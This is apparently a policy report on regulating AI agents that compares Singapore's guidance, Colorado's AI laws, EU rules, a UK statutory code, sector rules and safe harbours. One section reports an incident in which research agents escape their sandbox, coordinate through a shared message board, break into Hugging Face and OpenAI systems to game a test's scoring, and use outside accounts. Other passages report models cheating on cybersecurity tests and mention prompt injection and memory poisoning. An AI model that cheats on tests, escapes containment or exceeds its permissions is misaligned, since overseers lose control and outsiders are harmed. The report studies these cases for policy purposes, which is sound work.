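Results also depend on the task. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 9.1% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. And a cheating rate doesn't measure harm, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs could do more damage than one that cheats in 62.8% if far more people use it or it has access to more important systems.

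### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company to cheat on a test. That case was extreme, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

The first warnings came two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June for research models that the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 12 May one left a note for others on a shared internal service, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.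 After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests.

One of these tests measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards it applies to public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found one another again and began looking for ways to fool the scoring system.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. Most of the agents already had a correct answer, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

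Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company had already told law enforcement.

OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. By then, the agents had spent most of another week breaking into OpenAI's research systems. The company linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

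OpenAI locked away the research model responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. California sued OpenAI in November.

OpenAI also let three outsiders work at its offices for a total of six days. They were Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

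That is unusually open for a private company. But the investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's planned remedies. A regulator would most want to examine these, because they bear on whether OpenAI could have stopped the attack in May and whether it can prevent another.

### Would guidance or a statute have helped?

Guidance for deployers would probably have changed little. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so most of IMDA's advice applied to it, and the company already followed some of that advice. It tested the agents in a sealed-off environment, restricted their internet access and monitored its systems. But the environment had a way out through a shared service, and the warning from May didn't reach the right people.

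OpenAI also had information about the general danger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. The four competitors cooperated voluntarily, which supports the voluntary approach, but nobody could require them to act on the findings.

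A statute would have helped only if it covered models that weren't for sale. The draft in the previous section requires developers to test an agent before selling it, and OpenAI never planned to sell this one. The duty to identify agents wouldn't have helped either, because an agent that breaks into a system has no reason to present a credential naming its owner.

A duty to report near misses is more promising. If OpenAI had been required to report the escape of 26 May within 72 hours, a regulator would have known about it about six weeks before the attack. This assumes that the staff who saw the escape recognised it as one, and that the regulator knew what to do with the report. A rule that stops similar tests after an escape until someone independent finds the cause might have done even more. OpenAI resumed its tests within days of the July outage without understanding what the agents had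 been doing.

The EU already required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Commission couldn't enforce that duty until 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how an enforced duty would perform.

Inspectors can lose control of agents too. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. If a well-funded public institute can't always contain the agents it tests, it would struggle to certify that a company can.

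Shavell's conditions only partly favour liability in this case. OpenAI knows more about its models than any regulator and can afford to pay for the damage. But Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward, and it needed an AI model of its own just to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. If a smaller developer had run the agents and said nothing, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

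### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

Opponents of a statute can point to what OpenAI did next. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October it again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

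These measures are stricter than anything in Singapore's framework, and OpenAI adopted them faster than most legislatures could have passed a bill. They also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since a company that stops training loses time to rivals that don't. In the simple example, a company spends nothing on a safeguard that mostly protects other people, but OpenAI's behaviour suggests that reputation, or fear of a worse accident, can motivate a company far more than bearing 30% of the harm would.

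The September pause is good evidence for both binding law and voluntary guidance. A model had again reached the internet after OpenAI promised tighter isolation, so the first round of voluntary fixes wasn't enough. But this time OpenAI paused, whereas it had carried on after the escape in May.

The pauses also may not have been entirely voluntary. The EU had begun enforcing its rules on models in August, and American senators were citing the attack to argue for new laws. A company in that position may pause partly to head off regulation. If so, the threat of binding law helped bring about the pauses. If that threat faded, or a rival pulled ahead, OpenAI could shorten its reviews without breaking any legally enforceable promise.

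Above all, OpenAI is an atypical developer. It had the highest score on the White House commitments and the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, and after July it was under more scrutiny than its competitors. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and its own reviews won't apply to those models.

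## Why might a separate law on agents be unnecessary or premature?

A statute could apply to developers that OpenAI's own reviews don't cover. Opponents of a separate law on agents mostly accept that agents can do harm. They argue that general law already covers that harm, that nobody can define an agent well enough to regulate one, that legislatures keep postponing or rewriting early AI laws, and that these laws burden small firms and small countries the most.

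Many of the people who argue this way represent companies that would have to comply with such a law. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, is active in state debates. *Agentic AI* (2025), a report by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, treats companies' own accountability as the basis for responsible use. The centre is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton, which helps fund it along with more than 85 member companies. The report thanks Salesforce and Workday, which both sell agents. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* makes the free-market case against "costly new compliance mechanisms".

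Some of the arguments against a separate law come from officials with no product to sell. Singapore's ministers and four UK regulators say that existing rules already apply to agents, and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the AI law he signed in 2024. Industry funding is a good reason to check a group's figures, but it doesn't make the group's arguments wrong.

### General law and missing enforcement

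A company that uses an agent is already responsible for the agent's actions under contract, negligence, consumer and data protection law. Opponents of a separate law conclude that regulators should bring more cases before legislators add more duties. Recent events give this view some support. California sued OpenAI without a law on agents, and the UK's data protection regulator used its existing powers to get ten AI developers to change their practices or commit to changing them.

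Passing a statute doesn't pay for anyone to enforce it, either. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's 2024 AI law, sets aside $46,190 for the first year. Legislators assumed that the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra post to police AI in hiring, lending, housing and several other areas.

But the same law, though it creates no new right to sue, gives people information they need to use the rights they already have. A job applicant whom a hiring agent rejected because of race could already sue for discrimination in Colorado, but might never learn that software had played a part. Under the new law, the employer must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days and keep records for three years. Outside a few areas such as credit, a bigger budget for regulators would not have given people this information,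 because employers and landlords had no general duty to disclose it.

Regulators also have little to enforce until someone breaks a rule. When one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026, no outsider had yet reported a loss, so general American law gave officials little reason to step in. The argument against a separate law is therefore most convincing for agents that deal with a company's own customers, who at least know whom to complain to, and least convincing when agents harm strangers.

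### An unstable category

CIPL lists four core capabilities of agentic AI: autonomy, adaptability, learning from experience, and coordination of several agents. A statute that defined agents by this list would exclude the purchasing agent because it works alone, even though IMDA's framework includes it.

Colorado's new law avoids the word "agent" but defines the technology it covers too broadly. It applies to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. That arguably includes a pocket calculator when a landlord uses it to compare an applicant's salary with the rent. Legislators therefore had to exclude 14 technologies by name, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers. They excluded spreadsheets only if the spreadsheets require human analysis and don't use machine learning or language models,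 so the exclusion will cover fewer spreadsheets as software companies add AI assistants to them.

Another exclusion covers chatbots that provide information, recommendations or other content, if they aren't sold for making important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. Legislators wrote this exclusion in 2026, when agents were already common, but didn't specify whether it still applies when the same assistant also fills in and submits a rental application.

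These problems are real, but the law also limits most of its duties to output that "materially influences" a decision about something such as a job, a home or a loan, which leaves out nearly all calculators anyway. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. But a law built around a list of decisions doesn't cover a purchasing agent that wastes money or damages a supplier's website.

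A definition can also last if it describes what software does. The E-SIGN Act's description of electronic agents dates from 2000, long before language models, and still fits an AI agent that makes purchases. The unsettled meaning of "agent" is a much better reason to tie duties to abilities, such as making payments, than to have no duties.

### Do lawmakers understand what they are regulating?

The most detailed evidence on definitions comes from *Mind the Gap*, in which Osmond and Jego compared eleven texts with technical documents from six companies that build agents, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Besides the stress on "reasoning" and the scales of autonomy, they found two recurring mistakes:

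- **Counting agents.** Some texts require several agents working together, although a single one with write access to a database can do serious damage.
- **Assuming that agents learn.** Most agents run a model that doesn't change after release. They seem to remember because software feeds stored notes back into the model. A rule that required a new certificate whenever an agent "learned" could apply when nobody had altered the model.

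Osmond and Jego argue that because engineers aren't routinely included in drafting, the resulting rules shift liability from the parties that control the risk to parties that don't. Their main example is a company that builds its own agent from a freely downloadable model. They say the EU AI Act has no clear way to assign responsibility for what that agent does.

The example is weaker than it looks, because legislators can evidently assign duties to the party that made the risky change. Under Article 3 of the Act, a firm that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, so any high-risk duties would fall on the company that built the agent. Colorado also counts a firm as a developer if it deliberately modifies a system in a way that brings it under the law, and protects an earlier developer whose product someone else has repurposed. Byte Back (2026) reports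 that the state's draft regulations extend duties to "midstream developers", the firms in the middle of the chain.

Some of the technical claims also go too far. Osmond and Jego write that an agent's behaviour is strictly bounded by its instructions, permissions and surrounding code. Written instructions don't bind an agent that firmly, as prompt injection shows. An attacker can also change what an agent does later, without touching the model, by planting a false note among those it stores.

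The survey is better evidence against careless drafting than against legislation. Only one of the eleven texts, the EU AI Act, is a binding statute. Most of the others are guidance, official reports or international principles, and the list also includes an academic paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Guidance clearly has the same fault, and a sample with one statute can't show that legislators do worse. Osmond and Jego want governments to work with engineers to revise their frameworks, not abandon them.

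Their entry for Singapore covers the country's general AI framework from 2020. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents focuses on tools, permissions and identity, which is largely what they ask for. Officials wrote that framework as guidance after hearing from more than 60 companies, so they could probably write it as law.

Opponents reasonably reply that a mistake in guidance does little harm because companies can ignore it, while a mistake in a statute binds everyone until the legislature fixes it. Guidance can also change quickly. IMDA, for example, issued a new version of its framework after four months. This supports testing a rule as guidance first, but not keeping it voluntary once the wording works.

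### Colorado's first AI law never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. According to Byte Back, it imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. It would have covered an agent that screened job applicants, but not one that bought chairs.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI bill, SB24-205, on 17 May 2024 and sent legislators a letter about his reservations. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes his worry about state rules forming "a patchwork across the country". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association and some tech companies had urged him to reject the bill. In a joint letter a week after the signing, industry groups complained that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns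 unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024).

Colorado's AI law was due to start in February 2026. In August 2025, legislators moved the date to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, StateScoop reports. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes.

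Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it 13 days later. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the official record, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists what the new law leaves out, including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Besides the notices and records, the new law requires developers to document their systems' limits and lets people ask for a human review of a bad outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

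As of early December 2026, the new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then and published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

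Companies that break Colorado's new AI law in January 2027 may face no consequences. The state, xAI and the federal government agreed in April to suspend enforcement, and the judge's order covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, can't pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. For at least the first weeks of 2027, the law will therefore have little more force than Singapore's guidance. Even after that, until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

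Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, told CBS News, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Companies that prepared early for the 2024 law spent money on duties that never applied, and the law protected nobody in the meantime. Colorado's replacement of that law and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules are good evidence that an ambitious AI law with a distant start date may not take effect on time.

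Colorado's experience is much weaker evidence that such laws age badly. Polis and the industry groups made their main objections, about cost and a patchwork of state laws, in the month he signed the law, so changes in technology can't explain them. Because the law never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away. The fight ended in a narrower statute that almost every legislator supported, and a law that narrow might be in force today if the legislature had started with it in 2024.

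### What compliance costs

No one seems to have measured what a law on agents would cost companies. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of its new rules, a fair criticism of a state about to enforce them. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of a proposed rule's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

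Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*, which criticizes the 2024 law, cites an estimate that a similar Californian measure aimed at larger businesses would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. If every company paid that amount, it would take 4% of revenue from a firm with $500,000 in sales and 0.02% from one with $100 million. A small firm with one simple agent might pay less, but probably not the 200 times less needed to bring its share of revenue down to the larger firm's.

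The best measurements come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It took effect in May 2018 and, as a statute on agents would, required companies of all sizes to meet certain duties before any harm occurred.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after the GDPR. Exposed companies' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. This is the most direct support for the claim that small firms pay more.

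Small firms may also give up or never start. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The study relies heavily on timing, so other changes in the store could explain part of the drop.

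Some of the GDPR's effects faded within months. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the GDPR's effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

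Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing, as if data had become 20% more expensive. These reductions aren't necessarily losses, because the law was partly meant to persuade companies to keep less personal data. None of these four studies measures the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

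The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that holds personal data. A law limited to agents that can spend money or change records would apply to fewer companies, and some of its duties, such as setting a spending limit on a card, would cost almost nothing. It would probably still burden small firms more, because writing a policy or hiring a tester costs about the same whatever a company's size.

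Legislators can exempt small firms. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January, apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Colorado has no such exemption and covers non-profits too. An exemption based on revenue would be risky for agents because the damage an agent can do depends on its access, and a two-person company can run an agent for thousands of customers.

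Small countries have a similar problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that adapting an agent to one market's rules costs a foreign developer S$1 million a year, and that the developer makes a 20% profit on sales. It needs S$5 million of annual sales in that market to cover the cost. A developer with S$400 million of sales in the EU would adapt its agent, but one with S$3 million of sales in a small country would leave.

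A small country can avoid most of this cost by accepting the tests and documents that developers already prepare for a larger market, but it would then depend on rules that others wrote and may postpone. The cost is a strong argument against unusual national requirements, and a much weaker one against a duty that developers already meet elsewhere.

### How to tell whether waiting was right

A government that decides to wait should say in advance what would lead it to legislate. The number of reported accidents is a poor guide when reporting is voluntary, because a low number may only mean that companies did not disclose their accidents.

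Comparing the EU with Singapore would be more informative. The EU's duties for hiring agents begin in December 2027, when Singapore may still be relying mainly on guidance. In 2029, researchers could test the hiring agents of 200 consenting employers in each place. They could check whether each agent stays within its permissions, whether a human reviewer catches planted errors, and whether the logs show what happened. If the Singaporean agents did about as well, waiting would look sensible. However, the comparison would be biased because many developers sell the same agent in both places, so EU law might have improved the Singaporean agents too.

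The argument about definitions is easier to check. A government could write down the definition it would have enacted in 2026 and apply it to the 20 most widely used agents in 2029. If the definition excluded half of them, or covered thousands of ordinary payroll programs, waiting would have avoided a bad law.

Court and insurance records would test the claim that general law is enough. Waiting to pass a separate law would prove right if people harmed by a stranger's agent could usually identify the company behind it and recover their losses, but not if their claims kept failing because nobody had kept a log or the company had no money.

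The clearest sign of a mistake would be repeated harm to outsiders that a cheap safeguard against a known weakness would have prevented. The S$200,000 fraud in the earlier example wouldn't count, because the company lost its own money, but a series of similar frauds that emptied customers' accounts would.

Colorado should also produce some evidence. In January 2028 and January 2029, its attorney general has to report how many cases it brought, how many companies got time to fix a violation and how many of those did not. If most companies fixed their violations within the 60 days, that would suggest that even a lightly funded statute can change behaviour. If the xAI case is still holding up enforcement, most of these counts will probably be zero and won't support either side.

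## What can stand between guidance and a full statute?

A cumulative payment limit would have kept the loss in the S$200,000 fraud to S$10,000. IMDA could recommend such a limit, or Parliament could require every company to have one. A government can also give the recommendation some legal force without passing a general law on agents. The financial regulator could impose the limit on banks, a law could protect companies that use it from some lawsuits, or a ministry could require it in its contracts for buying agents.

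### The UK's planned code

The UK is preparing a statutory code that will affect some agents. On 12 May 2026, regulations took effect requiring the data protection regulator, the ICO, to write a code of practice on personal data in AI and automated decision-making. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that the regulations put no new duties on businesses. The firm doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027.

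The UK already has codes of this kind on other subjects. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act, in *PART 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), failing to follow a code doesn't by itself make anyone liable. But either side can use the code as evidence, and a court must take any relevant provision into account. Arnold & Porter expects the AI code to have the same legal effect, and says the ICO will also have to consider it when making enforcement decisions.

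Suppose an employer uses a hiring agent, and a manager approves 200 of its rejections in ten minutes, or one every three seconds. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions defines meaningful human involvement as active review before a decision takes effect, which rules out a token sign-off. If the code repeats this, the employer would have to explain why three seconds per applicant was enough, and the ICO could fine it for breaking the data protection law behind the code, by up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

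Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, describes the code as "non-binding", while Arnold & Porter considers it very different from non-binding guidance. Both descriptions are fair. Beyond the Vote also reports that the government left AI undefined so that the ICO could adapt the code as the technology changes. This avoids much of the trouble Colorado had with definitions, because the code explains duties that already apply to anyone who handles personal data. A company can't escape those duties by arguing that its product isn't AI.

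It is less clear how much the code will cover agents. The ICO expects it to have "implications for agentic AI" but also plans separate guidance on agents (ICO, 2026). The choice of document matters because courts must consider the code but don't have to consider the guidance.

The ICO's call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November, gives some idea of what either document might contain. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO set out its current expectations on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. It also lists some of the evidence the ICO wants, such as logs that reveal tampering, six-part identifiers for agents, and proof that an agent keeps separate sessions apart, all of which an inspector could check.

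The timetable may slip. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance on automated decisions in the summer, but the ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists it as forthcoming.

A statutory code's main weakness is that it can cover only what the statute behind it covers. The UK code could help a job applicant whom an agent rejected, but not a supplier whose website an agent knocked offline. A country with no suitable statute would have to pass one before it could issue a code.

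### Rules for one industry

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert, explicitly cover AI agents. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them, Tan reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies supply (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)).

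Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but it can affect how risky MAS considers a firm. MAS also licenses banks and can inspect them, so a bank has a much stronger reason to follow the guidelines than a furniture shop has to follow IMDA's framework. MAS can also turn its guidelines into binding rules, which it calls notices, without a new Act of Parliament. In 2019 it did this with key parts of its technology risk guidelines, through a notice on cyber hygiene.

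Supervisory guidelines aren't always quick to take effect or easy to comply with, though. MAS began consulting on these guidelines in November 2025. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on firms' capabilities apply from October 2028. Full effect will come almost three years after the draft, and ten months after the EU's postponed duties for hiring agents apply. Conventus Law expected the draft to require a major compliance effort from financial institutions.

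In July, MAS also published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper with banks and technology firms on controls specifically for agents. Agents can act faster than a person can intervene, so the paper proposes real-time safeguards that keep them within limits the institution has set (Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*). Fintech News Singapore adds that SAFR covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record about consequential decisions.

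In November the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for customers' agents and financial institutions. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can look like the customer, and the protocol should let a bank tell the two apart.

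Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why an agent should get "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). The comparison is useful because portfolio managers already work within written mandates, so a regulator could start from rules that firms know.

None of this is yet a binding rule on agents. But MAS could issue a notice requiring banks to apply a cumulative limit to payments that agents start. This would protect even companies that had never read IMDA's advice. Banks would first need a way to recognise an agent's payments, which is one reason to build the protocol before writing the rule.

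MAS supervises only financial institutions, so it can't tell a hospital how to run its agent or an AI laboratory how to test one.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives legal protection to firms that follow a specified standard. No firm has to follow the standard, but those that don't go without the protection. Several American states have written laws that refer to outside standards, often the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This voluntary document from 2023 organises a company's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, compares how the states use such standards:

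- **Texas** offers a defence to developers and deployers that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one.
- **Montana** requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards.
- **California and New York** require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they use outside standards.
- **Colorado**'s 2024 law, which never took effect, required deployers to follow a recognised framework and also offered a defence for doing so.

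The Texas law is the only one in force that works as a safe harbour, and it is narrower than Fryc's summary suggests. The section Fryc cites protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the framework. The law bans only a short list of misuses, mostly deliberate ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The defence therefore wouldn't help a company against a negligence claim from someone whose database its agent had deleted.

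Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go much further. They would protect developers from product liability claims if they test and audit their systems in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet on the risks they found. Deployers would need only a risk management framework based on outside standards. These bills would give officials information they now lack, but someone injured by a defective agent might get no compensation under product liability law because the developer had done the required testing and auditing and submitted the data sheet.

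Such a trade makes sense only if the standard reliably prevents harm, and NIST's framework is a poor candidate because it sets no threshold for compliance. Two companies could both follow it even if only one let its agent pay strangers. Singapore's framework has more relevant advice. *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, recommends the framework's steps and notes that some AI laws protect companies that follow good governance practices. A company might argue that Singapore's framework counts as "recognised" in Texas, but the framework leaves most thresholds to the company, so compliance would be almost as hard to judge as it is with NIST's.

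Legislators can reduce the problem by making the protection rebuttable, as the AI AGENT Act would for certified agents, so that a regulator can still act on evidence of a violation. A New York bill, S 1169, would let the attorney general designate standards besides NIST's. For agents, it would be better still to protect only companies that adopt a specific control, such as a payment limit the software can't exceed. A court can easily check whether a company had that control in place.

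### Guidance as evidence in court

Guidance can influence a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. Fryc quotes an American court that found industry standards "often highly probative" in deciding how careful a defendant should have been. Another held that advisory guidelines are admissible but "not conclusive".

Suppose a software company's agent permanently deletes a customer's records. The customer's lawyer could point out that official guidance recommends human approval before a permanent deletion, and the company would have to explain why it hadn't required it. A company that had required approval could cite the same guidance in its defence.

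Following the standards isn't a complete defence, however. Fryc cites punitive damages cases in which manufacturers had followed industry standards but behaved badly in other ways. One manufacturer knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't safely rely on having followed every published standard if it knew hidden text could hijack its agent and kept quiet.

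Fryc concludes that frameworks such as NIST's are becoming "de facto legal requirements". That seems too strong for AI agents, because the two decisions on care involved a school district and a cruise line, and neither was about AI. A judge also has to find the guidance useful. IMDA's framework, for example, could help show that a company needed some limit on payments, but not that a limit of S$10,000 was too high, because it lets companies choose the figure.

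Guidance also only helps show whether a firm was careless, so it doesn't help victims whose losses negligence law doesn't cover. Nobody can use it this way until the harm has happened.

### The government as a customer

A government can require more from companies that sell to it. For example, a ministry buying an agent to help citizens apply for social assistance could require the supplier to block personal details that the application doesn't need, keep logs and report incidents within 24 hours. If the supplier broke these terms, the ministry could withhold payment or end the contract. The ministry needs no new law to do this, and it can improve the terms with each new contract. Other customers may also benefit if the supplier sells them the same product.

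Small public bodies will find it harder to set contract terms for the AI tools they buy. A town council may not know what to ask for, and a large software company is unlikely to rewrite its standard contract for one council. A central agency that buys for the whole government would have more bargaining power. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO plans a "transparency resource" to help small firms and public bodies check data protection when they buy off-the-shelf AI tools.

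Purchasing terms don't bind companies that never sell to the government. Citizens whose data an AI agent handles usually can't enforce the terms, because they aren't parties to the contract.

### Laws that require only reports or records

A legislature can also pass a law that only requires companies to report incidents or keep records, without regulating how agents work. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly do this for the largest AI developers, though both also require them to publish safety plans. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

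Much depends on what counts as an incident. California's statute counts a developer's loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in May injured nobody, so it wouldn't have counted on that ground. A better definition for agents would cover any case where an agent gets past a restriction its operator has set or does something irreversible without authorisation, whether or not anyone is hurt.

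Companies may hide near misses if reporting them leads to a fine, so the law could bar the regulator from fining a company for a near miss it reports promptly. Anyone the company has harmed could still sue.

A record-keeping law would help victims more directly by making it easier to prove which firm was at fault. It could require any deployer whose agent can spend money or change other people's data to keep a log of the agent's actions for a year, and to produce the log if a court orders it. But neither reports nor records would stop an agent from making a bad payment, or compensate anyone for an accident that was nobody's fault.

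### Reserve powers and expiry clauses

Legislators who are unsure what rules agents need can give a minister the power to make them later. The UK code came about this way. In 2025 Parliament added section 124A to the Data Protection Act, which lets ministers make regulations requiring the ICO to write a code, and the government used that power for AI the next year. According to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), the regulations followed the "made negative" procedure, in which regulations become law without a vote and stay in force unless either House rejects them.

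Letting a minister make rules under an Act is fast, but the rules get less scrutiny. A broad power could let a minister impose rules on agents without a debate in Parliament, or the minister might never use the power at all. An Act could guard against both by limiting what the rules may cover and by naming a trigger. For example, if agents harmed outsiders through the same known weakness twice in a year, the minister would have to make a rule within six months or explain to Parliament why not. Singapore's government has so far declined to name such a trigger for its own guidance.

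Legislators who are ready to act but expect to get details wrong can use a review clause or an expiry clause. A review clause makes the government evaluate a law by a set date. An expiry clause ends the law, or part of it, unless the legislature renews it. Colorado's new law, for example, gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, but only until 2030.

Expiry clauses force supporters to show that a law works, but they can also end a useful law for unrelated reasons. An American law that protected companies from liability for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks starting in October 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Companies may also delay spending on complying with a duty they expect to expire. For agents, expiry seems best suited to details that become outdated quickly, such as a particular test method. Reporting and logging duties should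 continue under a review clause, since they produce the evidence for the review.

### How the forms compare

The ratings are rough, and a badly written rule of any kind could do worse.

| Form | Speed of revision | Who can enforce it | Protection of outsiders | Cost to firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory code | Usually a year or more | The regulator and courts, through the statute behind it | Good within the statute's subject, none outside it | Moderate, since firms can comply in other ways |
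| Sector guidelines or binding rules | Months to years | The sector's regulator, with penalties only for binding rules | Good if the regulator considers harm to strangers as well as customers | Often high |
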